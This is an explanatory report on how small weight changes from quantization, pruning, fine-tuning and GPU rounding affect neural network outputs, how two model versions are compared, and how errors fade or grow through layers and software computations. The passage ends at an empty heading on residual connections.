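# Small weight changes in deep networks and what they mean for comparing models

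## What a small weight change is and how two versions of a model are compared

A deep neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into scores for the possible answers. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers set during training, called weights or parameters. Present-day language models have billions of them. Developers often change the weights again after training. They round them to save memory, set some of them to zero, or train the model further on new material. Any such change is called a weight perturbation, and it produces a second version of the model. Anyone who wants to replace the first version with the second usually runs both on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with known answers, and checks that they get about the same share right.

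### From the input to the answer

A network is a stack of layers, and each layer is a row of units, or neurons. A unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, usually with a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function f to the sum. Berzal (2025), in *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions*, writes the result as f(w·x + b), where x is the list of incoming numbers, w the unit's weights and b the bias. A popular f for hidden layers, those between the input and the output, is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), relu(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Networks need a non-linear step like this because a stack of purely linear layers can do no more than one linear layer.

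The last layer produces one number per possible answer. That number is the logit, the raw score a network gives an answer before scores become probabilities. *Unraveling the Hessian* (2024), a paper on the behaviour of the loss around a network's weights, puts the whole computation in two steps that repeat layer by layer:

z⁽ᵖ⁾ = W⁽ᵖ⁾x⁽ᵖ⁾ + b⁽ᵖ⁾, then x⁽ᵖ⁺¹⁾ = relu(z⁽ᵖ⁾)

Here W⁽ᵖ⁾ is the table of weights in layer p, and z for the last layer is the list of logits. A change to a weight in layer p first alters z⁽ᵖ⁾ and can affect the logits only through later layers.

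The softmax function converts logits into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). A larger logit gets a larger probability, so the top answer is the same whether ranked by logit or by probability. In a language model, each logit belongs to a possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Under greedy decoding, the program appends the top token to the text and runs the network again, so one different token early in a reply changes the input to every later step.

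Cross-entropy, the usual loss for a choice among answers, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct answer, averaged over the items. Any change in that probability affects the loss. Accuracy is the share of items on which the top answer is correct, so it can change only if a top answer changes. Flatness is how little the loss rises when the weights move a given distance from their trained values, and sharpness is its opposite.

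### A network small enough to work by hand

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two possible answers:

a = relu(x₁ − 2x₂) and b = relu(0.5x₁ + x₂)

z₁ = a + b and z₂ = 0.5a + 2b

Two perturbations each add 0.1 to a single weight. One raises the first weight of a from 1.0 to 1.1, and the other raises the first weight of b from 0.5 to 0.6.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Weights | a | b | z₁ | z₂ | Top answer |
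|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | original | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | a changed | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | b changed | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | original | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | tie |
| (1, 0) | a changed | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.55 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | b changed | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2 |

On input (1, 1), the change to a has no effect. The sum inside the ReLU goes from −1 to −0.9, which is still negative, so a stays at zero and the rest of the network receives the same input as before. This is an example of failed disruption propagation, in which an error inside a computation is lost before it reaches the output. The term comes from work on software in Langdon's *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming* (2022).

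The change to b does change the scores on the same input, from (1.5, 3.0) to (1.6, 3.2), and the probability of answer 2 rises from 0.818 to 0.832. If answer 2 is correct, the loss on this item falls from 0.201 to 0.184, while accuracy doesn't change. The score margin is the gap between the two highest logits on one input, and a perturbation has to close that gap to change the answer. Here the margin widened from 1.5 to 1.6.

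Input (1, 0) is a border input, one on which two or more answers tie, or nearly tie, for the top score. The same two changes now produce opposite answers. The change to b still shifts the scores by 0.1 and 0.2, and only the margin is different. A tester who wants to detect a weight change can therefore look for inputs with a small margin or inputs on which the scores shift a lot. Sensitive samples are inputs of the second kind, constructed so that the output changes as much as possible when the weights change.

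### Where small weight changes come from

Quantization stores weights with fewer bits by rounding every weight slightly. *When Lower Reconstruction Loss Hurts* (2026) describes a common scheme that divides each row of weights into small groups and gives each group its own scale, which is the distance between neighbouring permitted values. Each weight is then rounded to the nearest permitted value. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.70 and the format has 4 bits, with seven steps on the positive side. The scale is 0.70 / 7 = 0.1, so a weight of 0.23 becomes 0.2 and a weight of 0.04 becomes zero.

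The size of such a change depends heavily on the number of bits. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) measured the rounding error in small language models with groups of 64 weights. Its signal-to-noise ratios correspond to a typical error of about 0.6% of the typical weight at 8 bits, 2.5% at 6 bits, 11% at 4 bits and 26% at 3 bits. Rounding turned 0.9% of the weights into exactly zero at 8 bits, 15.8% at 4 bits and 35.3% at 3 bits.

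Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) compared two rules for choosing which ones. Magnitude pruning removes every weight whose absolute value is below a threshold. Wanda, a later method, multiplies each weight's absolute value by the typical strength of its input and removes the weights with the lowest results. The experiments removed up to 60% of the weights, so a pruned model can differ greatly from the original even when each removed weight was close to zero.

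Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new data. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared released models before and after fine-tuning and counted the weights whose stored values had not changed. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, typically left between 0.6% and 18.8% of the weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers left between 36% and 92% unchanged. The number format is part of the reason so many weights stayed the same. These models store their weights in bf16, a 16-bit format with only 7 bits for the fraction. Just above 1.0, neighbouring bf16 values are 0.0078 apart, so a much smaller update is lost when the weight is stored. When Zhu and colleagues made the updates larger by raising the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity went away.

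Researchers also add random noise to weights deliberately. As a control, *Bits or permutations?* replaces the rounding error in each group with independent Gaussian noise of equal size, which separates the effect of rounding from that of any disturbance that large. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, used noise to explore the weights near those of a trained model. They made 500 noisy copies and scored each on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, writing and chemistry. Copies that ranked high on one task often ranked low on others, and this specialization was stronger in larger models. Gan and Isola interpret this as evidence that many task experts lie close to the trained weights. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains from selecting such copies and letting them vote. But on most reasoning tasks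 they did as well or better by freezing every weight and adding a random bias to the logits, so an improvement after random weight noise is weak evidence about the weights themselves.

A model's answers can also change while its stored weights stay the same. Graphics processors (GPUs) add up long sums in pieces, and the low-level program for each operation, called the kernel, sets the order of the additions. The hardware rounds as it adds, so the order affects the result. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in bf16. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1.0 and the next bf16 number, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If the processor adds them to 1.0 one at a time, each is too small to change it, and the total stays at 1.0.

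The order can vary for reasons users do not control. Servers process requests from several users in one batch, and kernels split their sums differently depending on the batch size, as *LLM-42* (2026) explains. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) says that varying batch size is the largest source of such inconsistency and that the remedy is to use kernels that split sums the same way for every batch size. A single device usually repeats its own results, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), but the order can differ between GPU designs because they may use different kernels.

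These tiny differences matter at border inputs. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which two runs of the same model diverged at a token where the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. They ran each model with greedy decoding under twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve combinations in bf16, and zero with 32-bit arithmetic. Exact ties are not rare either. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) found that the two highest bf16 logits were equal at 1.16% of greedy steps in the median case.

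During training, the same rounding differences do change the stored weights. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) repeatedly trained an image classifier from the same starting weights, with the data in the same order. The finished networks agreed on every test image when trained on ordinary processors. When they were trained on GPUs, their weights diverged within 100 steps, and they disagreed on 3.7% of the images.

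Some compression leaves the weights unchanged. A language model keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache, and rounding that cache alters the logits. Felicio analyses cache rounding together with weight rounding, pruning and noise, because they all affect the answer by shifting the logits.

### Counting the differences between two versions

A tester can count the differences between two versions' answers to the same items in several ways. A flip is a change in the top answer or top token on one input, whether or not either answer is correct. Churn is the share of test items that go from right to wrong or from wrong to right between the two versions. If the correct option is C and the versions choose A and B, the item counts as a flip but not toward churn.

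Published work often uses the two words differently. Bhojanapalli and colleagues define churn as any disagreement between two models' predictions, which this report would call a rate of flips. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, use "flips" for changes between right and wrong, which this report calls churn. They leave out changes from one wrong answer to another, and report that including them on multiple-choice tests would raise their figures by another 20–40%. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) uses "flips" in the same way and divides them into "leapfrogs", where only the compressed model is right, and "drops", where only the original is. Felicio's flip rate counts all changes in the top token, whether right or wrong. A reader needs to check which changes each paper counts before comparing their percentages.

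The wording of a free-text reply can change without changing the label a judge assigns to it. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) compared chat models with their 8-bit copies. The copies worded most replies differently, but the judge's label changed on 3–10% of prompts and the overall rate did not shift. A greedy rerun of the original weights changed nothing, so the rewording came from the compression. That control works only without random sampling, because two sampled runs of the same 16-bit weights received different labels on 15.1% of prompts for one model and 18.9% for another.

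Counting changed answers misses changes in probability that don't flip the answer. Two other measures compare the probability distributions that the two versions give on the same input, p for the original and q for the altered one. KL divergence is Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)), summed over the possible answers or tokens v, which is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities, weighted by p. Total variation is ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|, the amount of probability that has moved from some answers to others. For the change to b in the small network, total variation on input (1, 1) is 0.014 and KL divergence is about 0.0007, and the answer does not flip. Dutta and colleagues call measures of this kind distance metrics because they express how far a version has moved from the original. They contrast them with capability metrics such as accuracy, which can improve even when the distance is large.

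Most comparisons report the net accuracy difference, which is the accuracy of one version minus that of the other. It equals the gains minus the losses, whereas churn is their sum. To call two versions equivalent, a tester also needs to set a tolerance in advance, which is the largest accuracy difference they will treat as negligible.

Two models can have similar accuracy but disagree on many items. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) points out that if one model scores 90% and another 91%, they may disagree on as few as 1% of the items or as many as 19%. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tested a reward model, which scores replies by how good they are, before and after 4-bit quantization. Accuracy changed by 0.03 percentage points, although 60 of the 2,985 decisions became wrong and 59 became right. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707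 comparisons between a compressed model and its original from public test records. The two versions had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different items right.

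## Why errors fade in long chains of operations that lose information

In the small network worked by hand above, one weight change disappeared at a ReLU before reaching the scores. Research on software testing suggests that such losses are common in long computations and offers a general reason for them. The argument comes mainly from William Langdon, David Clark and Justyna Petke, computer scientists at University College London, who presented it as a theory of software robustness at the software engineering conference ESEC/FSE (2021). The supporting experiments use evolved programs, random arithmetic expressions and hand-written software, but no neural networks.

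### How an operation erases an error

Both 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 give 8, so the sum alone does not show which pair was added. Langdon notes that adding two 32-bit numbers takes in up to 64 bits of information and gives out at most 32. Most computer operations also map many inputs to one output. The exceptions are reversible operations, such as changing a number's sign, where the output determines the input.

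If an error changes a value inside a program, a later operation may give the same result for the wrong value as for the right one. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs with Real Faults* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2020) describes a faulty line that computes 3x where the correct line computes 2 + x. The program then takes the remainder after division by 4. For x = 5, the two lines give 15 and 7, which both leave a remainder of 3, so the program returns the right answer. For x = 4, the remainders are 0 and 2, so the program returns the wrong answer.

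An operation can also lose information and still pass an error on. If an error turns the 5 in 3 + 5 into a 6, the sum becomes 9 instead of 8. Exact addition always passes on an error in one input when the other input is correct, so fewer operations erase errors than lose information.

In a long chain, an error has many chances to be erased by an operation that loses information. Once a value is back to what it would have been without the error, everything computed from that value alone is also correct, and the error can return only by another route. If each step erases a fixed share of the errors that reach it, the share that survives falls exponentially with the number of steps.

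### The integer experiment

Langdon measured this decline in programs produced by genetic programming, which starts with random programs, keeps those that score best on a task and combines their parts into new ones. Each program is a tree with numbers as its leaves. Each operation combines two values and passes the result up one level, and the operation at the root gives the output. Given a position J, the program had to compute the Fibonacci number at that position, for the first 20 numbers in the sequence. The building blocks were J, the integers from 0 to 3, addition, subtraction, multiplication and a function named SRF, which looks up the program's own answer for an earlier position or returns a default value if that position is not available.

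Langdon ran the process ten times, each time for 1,000 generations of 50,000 programs with no limit on program size, and took one program from each run. The ten programs had 771 to 131,159 nodes (leaves and operations) and were 33 to 663 levels deep. Five of them computed all 20 numbers correctly.

The experiment then disturbed the value at every node of every program, one node at a time, on each of the 20 test cases. One version added 1 to the value, and the other replaced it with a random 32-bit integer. There were 9,743,720 disturbances in all, and 99.7% of the test outputs stayed the same.

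That percentage pools all ten programs, so it mostly reflects the largest ones. In the smallest program, adding 1 changed at least one test output at 7.5% of the nodes, while in the most robust program it did so at 0.03%. The average is about 1.3% if each program counts equally.

In most of the programs, more than 99% of the nodes where a disturbance could change the output were within eight levels of the root. Three programs had longer tails, but no disturbance travelled more than 31 levels and still changed an output. The share of disturbances that survived a given number of levels fell at a rate between exp(−depth/3) and exp(−depth/5), depending on the program. The table gives both rates as percentages.

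| Levels travelled | Share surviving at exp(−depth/3) | Share surviving at exp(−depth/5) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18.9% | 36.8% |
| 10 | 3.6% | 13.5% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.8% |

Each level removes between 18% and 28% of the disturbances that reach it, so half are gone after 2 to 3.5 levels.

Langdon examined the cases where a disturbance of +1 stopped at the same node on all 20 tests. In 20% of them, it stopped at a multiplication whose other input was zero. In the rest, it stopped at SRF, nearly always because SRF returned its default value with and without the disturbance. Addition and subtraction stopped none of them, as expected with exact arithmetic.

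The size of the error doesn't affect the result of either operation. Zero times anything is zero, and SRF returns the same default however far out of range the requested position is. Large and small disturbances therefore faded almost equally often. In the largest program, adding 1 changed an output at 0.127% of the nodes, and a random integer did so at 0.121%.

Two features of the experiment favour a finding of robustness. Langdon disturbed each test case separately and let SRF look up the undisturbed answers to earlier ones, so an error at one position could not affect later positions. Evolution without a size limit also produces a lot of useless code. A branch that is multiplied by zero can contain thousands of nodes, and every disturbance in it counts as harmless, so the 99.7% partly measures how much of the code had no effect on the output.

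### Random expressions and rounding

In *Dissipative Polynomials*, Langdon, Petke and Clark (2021) generated ten expressions at random, so useless code in evolved programs cannot explain their results. Each expression had 12,500 additions and multiplications in ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. On average, half the leaves were the input x, and the rest were nonzero constants between −1 and 1. The researchers replaced one randomly chosen part of each expression with another random part, and compared the results before and after at 1,001 values of x between −1 and 1.

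In nine of the ten expressions, the change was between 142 and 325 levels below the root, and the output was identical at every value of x. In the tenth, the change was only 47 levels down, and it altered 26 of the 1,001 outputs, typically by 0.00000005.

One of the nine changes replaced a single x with an expression of 67 nodes, which altered the value at that point by about 1 on every test except x = 0. Two levels up, a multiplication shrank the typical difference to about 0.0001. The next operation added −0.801, and rounding removed the remaining difference at 18 more values of x. Rounding also removes 0.0016 when a processor adds it to 1.0 in a 16-bit sum. The values matched exactly on 205 of the 1,001 tests by the ninth level, and on all of them after 113 levels.

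A difference can grow or shrink as it moves up the tree, but the number of tests that differ never increases, because each change has only one route to the root, and a test that agrees at one point on that route agrees at every later point. Langdon (2022), in *Deep Genetic Programming Trees are Robust*, found the same pattern in random expressions with up to 750,000 operations. Even with 1,501 test cases, deep changes seldom affected any of them.

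Because all the constants and inputs are between −1 and 1, multiplying by a leaf almost always makes a difference smaller, and rounding can then remove it. Expressions with many larger constants would have amplified many of the differences before rounding could remove them.

### Programs written by people

Hand-written software also absorbs errors, though less completely. In *Correctness Attraction*, Danglot, Preux and colleagues (2016) tested ten Java programs of 42 to 568 lines, including a sorting routine, a sudoku solver and several encryption programs. In each run, they changed one value once, either by adding 1 to an integer or by flipping a true-or-false value. They tried every possible place and moment for a fixed set of inputs. The output was still correct in 67.8% of the 2,917,701 runs.

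One example is a loop that counts down from a starting number. It divides each count by four, drops the remainder, and combines the results by setting each binary digit of the answer to 1 if that digit is 1 in any of them. With starting numbers up to 100, adding 1 to a single count changed the answer in only 5 of 4,950 runs. Those runs started from 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63, which are next to a boundary because adding 1 carries into a new binary digit. Similarly, a small shift in the logits can change a model's answer at a border input.

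Mutation testing makes small changes to a program's source code and checks whether the tests detect them. In *Deep Mutations have Little Impact*, Langdon applied it to VIPS, an image-processing program written in C. More than 53% of the altered versions compiled and produced identical output. Failed disruption propagation, in which a change alters the program's internal state but not its output, made up only about 10% overall, so most of the robustness must have had other causes, such as changes to code that never ran. But almost none of the changes that altered the internal state affected the output if they were more than 30 nested function calls deep. Langdon (2024) describes the same tendency in deeply nested C and C++ code generally.

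The strongest evidence against a general rule that errors fade comes from real bugs. Jahangirova and colleagues used a collection of 386 bugs from six Java projects and ran the faulty and corrected versions of individual methods (short, named pieces of a program) on the same inputs. In 139,010 of 258,372 runs, the bug changed something visible outside the method. In the rest, it changed no internal value, so they found no error that arose inside a method and then vanished before the end. When they used artificial faults instead, the error vanished in 3.7% of runs.

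They then ran one of the six projects, a compiler, as a whole program. Errors vanished before the final output in 11.4% of 528 runs, although all of those runs came from four bugs. Figures from earlier studies range from 7.4% to 78%, but those studies differ in what they count.

These results fit the explanation by depth better than they first appear to. In 35% of the methods, the correction changed a return statement or added a condition that ended the method directly, so the error had no chain of operations to pass through. More errors faded in a whole program, where the chain is longer. But the Java results do show that the 99.7% from the evolved programs does not apply to software in general. The rate depends on how far the fault is from the output and on which operations lie between them.

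### More tests, or closer checks

If errors fade exponentially, running more tests on the final output is an inefficient way to find deep faults. Suppose a disturbance survives d levels with probability exp(−d/k), independently on each of n tests. The expected number of tests that reveal it is n × exp(−d/k), which falls below one once d exceeds k × ln(n). With k between 3 and 5, as in the Fibonacci programs, running ten times as many tests increases that depth by only 7 to 12 levels. A tester would need about 22,000 tests to expect one visible failure from a fault 50 levels down if k is 5, and about 17 million if k is 3.

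Langdon and colleagues suggest the same logarithmic relationship between the number of tests and the depth at which changes disappear, but have not proved it. Real tests can do worse than the formula predicts because they aren't independent. In the Fibonacci programs, disturbances died away at almost the same rate on all the test cases, so extra cases gave little new information.

Moving the check closer to the fault helps much more. By the rates in the table, a check five levels above a disturbance would detect 19% to 37% of disturbances on a single test, while a check 20 levels above it would detect less than 2%. Langdon recommends a distance of no more than five to seven levels. In *Dissipative Arithmetic*, Langdon (2022) writes that checks should be as close to the defect as practical. Developers rarely know in advance where the defect is, so Langdon's 2024 paper proposes placing many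 checks close together throughout the program. The paper also uses the argument to explain why software companies prefer to test small modules separately.

Jahangirova and colleagues make a narrower recommendation, to check intermediate values only in tests of a whole system. For a single method, they found that these checks caught nothing that a thorough check of the result would miss.

For two versions of a neural network, the equivalent of a close check is to run the same input through both and compare the values just after the altered layer. This can detect a change that does not affect any benchmark answer, but it cannot show whether the change matters, because a difference that later layers always erase is harmless. Langdon is concerned about errors that fade on every test but reach the output when a customer's input differs from the test inputs.

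### Which premises hold for neural networks

The immediate effect of a weight perturbation resembles that of Langdon's disturbances. Adding δ to a weight whose input is x adds δx to the unit's sum, so the error grows with the size of the input and is zero when the input is zero. Unlike a disturbance to a single run, the weight change is present every time someone uses the model.

Networks also contain operations that lose information, such as rounding and the ReLU. Choosing the final answer loses the most, since a language model reduces tens of thousands of logits to one token, and a benchmark then reduces the answer to right or wrong. Every network loses information at this stage, even if its earlier layers preserve every error.

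All of these remove an error only if it is small enough or goes in the right direction. In the network worked by hand, unit a had a sum of −1, so its ReLU would hide any decrease and any increase of up to 1, but an increase of 2 would make its output positive. Similarly, an error doesn't change the final answer if it is too small to overcome the score margin. The Fibonacci result that large and small errors fade alike therefore shouldn't apply to these networks. It came from multiplication by exact zeros and from default values, and many current language models use smooth activation functions that rarely produce an exact zero.

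The layout of the computation is different too. In Langdon's trees, each value has one route to the output, and a single operation can block it. In a typical network, a unit sends its output to many units in the next layer, and an error disappears only if every route erases it. A level of a tree isn't comparable to a layer of a network either, because one layer performs thousands or millions of multiplications and additions. Applying exp(−depth/3) to a model with 30 layers would be unjustified.

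Langdon also made one change at a time, usually far from the output, whereas quantization typically rounds weights in nearly every layer, including some close to the output where few operations remain to absorb the error. When a language model writes text, one changed token can also affect all later tokens. The Fibonacci experiment excluded this kind of feedback by design.

The most doubtful premise is that the operations between the error and the output tend to shrink it. Training adjusts a network so that differences between inputs lead to different answers, and layers that preserve or enlarge those differences can do the same to an error. Networks also vary in how much information they lose. Thurn, Jefferson and Erdmenger (2024) tried to reconstruct input images from the values in successive layers, and found that the loss depended on the network's starting conditions as well as its depth.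 They used the quality of the reconstructions to predict which starting conditions would allow a deep network to train.

Researchers had earlier proposed that networks learn by compressing their inputs, discarding irrelevant details in a distinct phase of training. According to Communications of the ACM, an independent team that tried to reproduce this compression phase did not find it consistently, even in networks that performed well on new data.

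*Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models* (2026) provides direct evidence that errors can build up. Its experiments distorted the weights of language models one block of layers after another, so each block received slightly wrong inputs and added its own error. Even when the distorted weights kept their original mean and variance, a 135-million-parameter model collapsed once about two-thirds of its network had changed. An 8-billion-parameter model held up far better through the first half of its layers.

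## How a weight change passes through the layers of a neural network

Errors in Langdon's programs died out within a few levels, while errors in the distorted language models built up from block to block. In a neural network, the error from a small weight change can shrink or grow as it passes through the later layers, depending on the input and those layers' weights. Calculating which will happen takes only a few steps.

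### The first-order estimate

Suppose the weights of layer p change by ΔW⁽ᵖ⁾. The layer still receives the same input x⁽ᵖ⁾, so its sums change by exactly ΔW⁽ᵖ⁾x⁽ᵖ⁾. The activation function then multiplies each small change by its slope at that point, which for a ReLU is 1 if the sum is positive and 0 if it is negative. The next layer's weights mix the results, and so on up to the logits. If D⁽ᵖ⁾ is a table with the slopes of layer p on its diagonal, the change in the logits of a network with L layers is

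Δz⁽ᴸ⁾ ≈ W⁽ᴸ⁾D⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ ⋯ W⁽ᵖ⁺¹⁾D⁽ᵖ⁾ · ΔW⁽ᵖ⁾x⁽ᵖ⁾

Adding up the contributions of all the changed layers gives Δz ≈ J·Δw, where Δz is the change in the logits and Δw is the list of all weight changes. J is the Jacobian, a table of how fast each logit changes with each weight.

In the small network worked by hand, unit b has a slope of 1 on input (1, 1), so the estimate multiplies the change of 0.1 by the output weights 1 and 2. Unit a has a slope of 0, so its estimate is 0. Both estimates match the table exactly.

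The estimate becomes inexact when weights in two layers change together. If the weight from b to answer 2 also rises from 2 to 2.1, the estimated increase in z₂ is 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35, but the true increase is 0.36 because the product of the two changes adds another 0.01. When a ReLU switches on, the estimate misses its effect entirely. For example, raising the first weight of a by 2 moves its sum from −1 to 1 and adds 1 to z₁, but the estimated increase is zero.

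Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Mutations for Deep and Recurrent Neural Networks through Output Gradients*, used the estimate to train networks by evolution, which relies on random weight changes. Adding equal noise to every weight tends to destroy what a large network can already do, so they divided each weight's change by how sensitive the outputs were to that weight. In some tasks this let them evolve networks with hundreds of thousands of connections or more than a dozen layers, where ordinary random changes had failed.

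### A product of gains

A layer's gain is the size of a disturbance when it leaves the layer divided by its size when it arrived, where size is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Together, the later layers multiply the disturbance by the product of their gains, so small differences in gain at each layer become large differences over many layers.

| Gain per layer | After 10 layers | After 25 layers | After 50 layers |
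|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.072 | 0.005 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.28 | 1.64 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 10.8 | 117 |

With a gain of 0.9, a disturbance 50 layers below the output almost disappears. With a gain of 1.1, it grows 117-fold.

These numbers mean little unless they are compared with the growth of the signal. Suppose each layer of a purely linear network multiplies its input by 1.1. The effect of a 1% change to the first layer grows 117-fold over the next 50 layers, but the signal grows by the same factor, so the output still changes by 1%. A 1% change to the last layer also changes the output by 1%, because it acts on a signal that the earlier layers have already enlarged. The position of a change matters only if the network amplifies disturbances and signals at different rates, which can happen because of activation functions, biases or normalization.

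### The worst case for a ReLU network

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, proved a limit on how far the logits can move. It applies to ReLU networks with d layers and no biases. If U₁, …, U_d are the changes to the weight tables W₁, …, W_d, then

‖Δz‖ ≤ e · B · (‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ ⋯ ‖W_d‖) · (‖U₁‖/‖W₁‖ + ⋯ + ‖U_d‖/‖W_d‖)

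- B is the greatest length an input can have. A longer input makes every later signal larger, and the error with it.
- ‖W‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a weight table can stretch any vector. The product of the norms is therefore the largest possible gain of the whole stack. The ReLUs add nothing to it, since a ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors.
- The sum adds up the relative changes of the layers. Each layer's relative change counts equally, whatever its position, for the same reason as in the linear network.
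- The constant e, about 2.718, covers the interaction between changed layers. The result requires each ‖U‖ to be at most 1/d of the corresponding ‖W‖, so a changed layer can stretch an arriving error by at most (1 + 1/d)‖W‖. Over d layers the extra factor is at most (1 + 1/d)ᵈ, which is always below e.

The proof bounds the error layer by layer, from input to output. The error after each layer is at most the previous layer's error, amplified by the changed weights, plus the error introduced by the change in the layer's own weights. No logit can move by more than the final bound, so a perturbation cannot change the model's prediction if the gap between the top two logits is more than twice that bound.

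The bound is far too loose to predict typical behaviour. In a random ReLU network with wide layers and weights scaled so that the signal keeps its length on average, a small disturbance typically has a gain of 1 per layer, but the spectral norm of each weight matrix is about 2.8. The product of these norms over 20 layers is about a billion. To grow that much, a disturbance would have to point in the most stretched direction at every layer and lose nothing at any ReLU. A typical disturbance is spread over many directions, and inactive units block about half of it at each layer.

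Neyshabur and colleagues wanted a guarantee about errors on new data, so their result had to hold for every possible input. Their proof also gives a formula for how much random noise the weights can safely take:

σ = γ / (42 · d · B · βᵈ⁻¹ · √(h ln(4hd)))

Noise with this standard deviation, σ, keeps every logit within γ/4 of its original value with probability at least one half, where γ is the margin, β the spectral norm of each layer and h the number of units per layer. For 10 layers of 1,000 units with β = 2, B = 1 and γ = 1, σ is about 0.00000005. If the weights look random, a typical one is about 0.03, so the formula allows noise of roughly a millionth of a typical weight's size. Rounding weights to 8 bits causes errors thousands of times larger, and models usually still work.

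El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019) make the same criticism of spectral bounds in *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*. The norms are rarely below 1, so their product grows exponentially with depth. Their analysis covers random failures, which partly cancel. If an output is the average of n equally important units and each fails independently with a small probability p, the variance of the error is about p/n. If the output depends on a single unit, the variance is about p. Width can therefore reduce the effect of random errors, which worst-case bounds ignore because they allow for no cancellation. However, the approximation needs a smooth network, and they note that it fails for ReLUs.

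Theorists still use the worst-case result. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) lists extensions of it to adversarial inputs and networks that process graphs, but questions whether guarantees about new data need such a bound.

### Ordered and chaotic networks

To find the typical gain, physicists and computer scientists studied networks with random weights. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, analysed very wide layers whose weights have variance σ_w²/N, where N is the number of units, and whose biases have variance σ_b². Their main example is tanh, an activation function that squeezes every sum into the range from −1 to 1. In such a network, the mean squared size of the sums settles at a fixed value q*, often within four layers. The squared length of a small random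 disturbance grows on average by

χ₁ = σ_w² · E[f′(√q* · ζ)²]

per layer, where f′ is the slope of the activation function, ζ is a standard normal random number and E is the average over it. The gain in length is the square root of χ₁, so gains of 0.9 and 1.1 correspond to χ₁ = 0.81 and 1.21.

If χ₁ is below 1, the network is ordered, and two nearby signals become more alike with every layer. In a chaotic network, where χ₁ is above 1, large weights pull nearby signals apart while tanh keeps each signal at its usual length, so the difference between them grows relative to their length. The growth stops when their similarity has fallen to a certain level.

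Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) point out in *Deep Information Propagation* that changing a weight amounts to changing the sums in the same layer, so the ordered regime also erases most of a weight change and the chaotic regime enlarges it. They tested this on random networks with 240 layers of 300 units by measuring the gradient, which is how fast the loss changes with each weight. Gradients shrank exponentially towards the input in ordered networks and grew exponentially in chaotic ones, over many orders of magnitude.

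A network in which signals fade too quickly cannot learn. Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on two sets of small images. Training worked for networks with up to about six times as many layers as the depth scale, which is the number of layers it takes for the difference between two signals to get e times closer to its final value. In an ordered network the depth scale is −1/ln χ₁. If the network damps disturbances by 10% per layer (a gain of 0.9), the depth scale is 4.7 layers and the limit would be about 28 layers, so a plain 50-layer network of this kind would probably be untrainable. Trainable deep networks are therefore likely to start near the edge of chaos, the boundary between the ordered and chaotic regimes, where a disturbance neither grows nor shrinks much.

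The theory describes only untrained networks, and the version by Schoenholz and colleagues does not cover ReLUs. According to *On the Selection of Initialization and Activation Function for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), information fades polynomially with depth, instead of exponentially, for ReLU-like functions at the edge of chaos.

Real layers also have finite width, so the gain varies randomly from layer to layer. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (Caesar, 2026) gives the example of a squared distance that each layer multiplies by either 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The average over many networks stays at 1, but only because a few networks have many factors of 1.1. In most networks, the squared distance falls by 1% every two layers, because 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. A typical narrow network therefore damps disturbances more than the theory for infinitely wide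 layers predicts. For tanh networks with 64 units per layer at the theoretical edge of chaos, Caesar found that the median squared gradient 96 layers below the output was 8% of its value at the output. Raising the weight variance to correct for the width increased this to 83%.

### Residual connections and normalization

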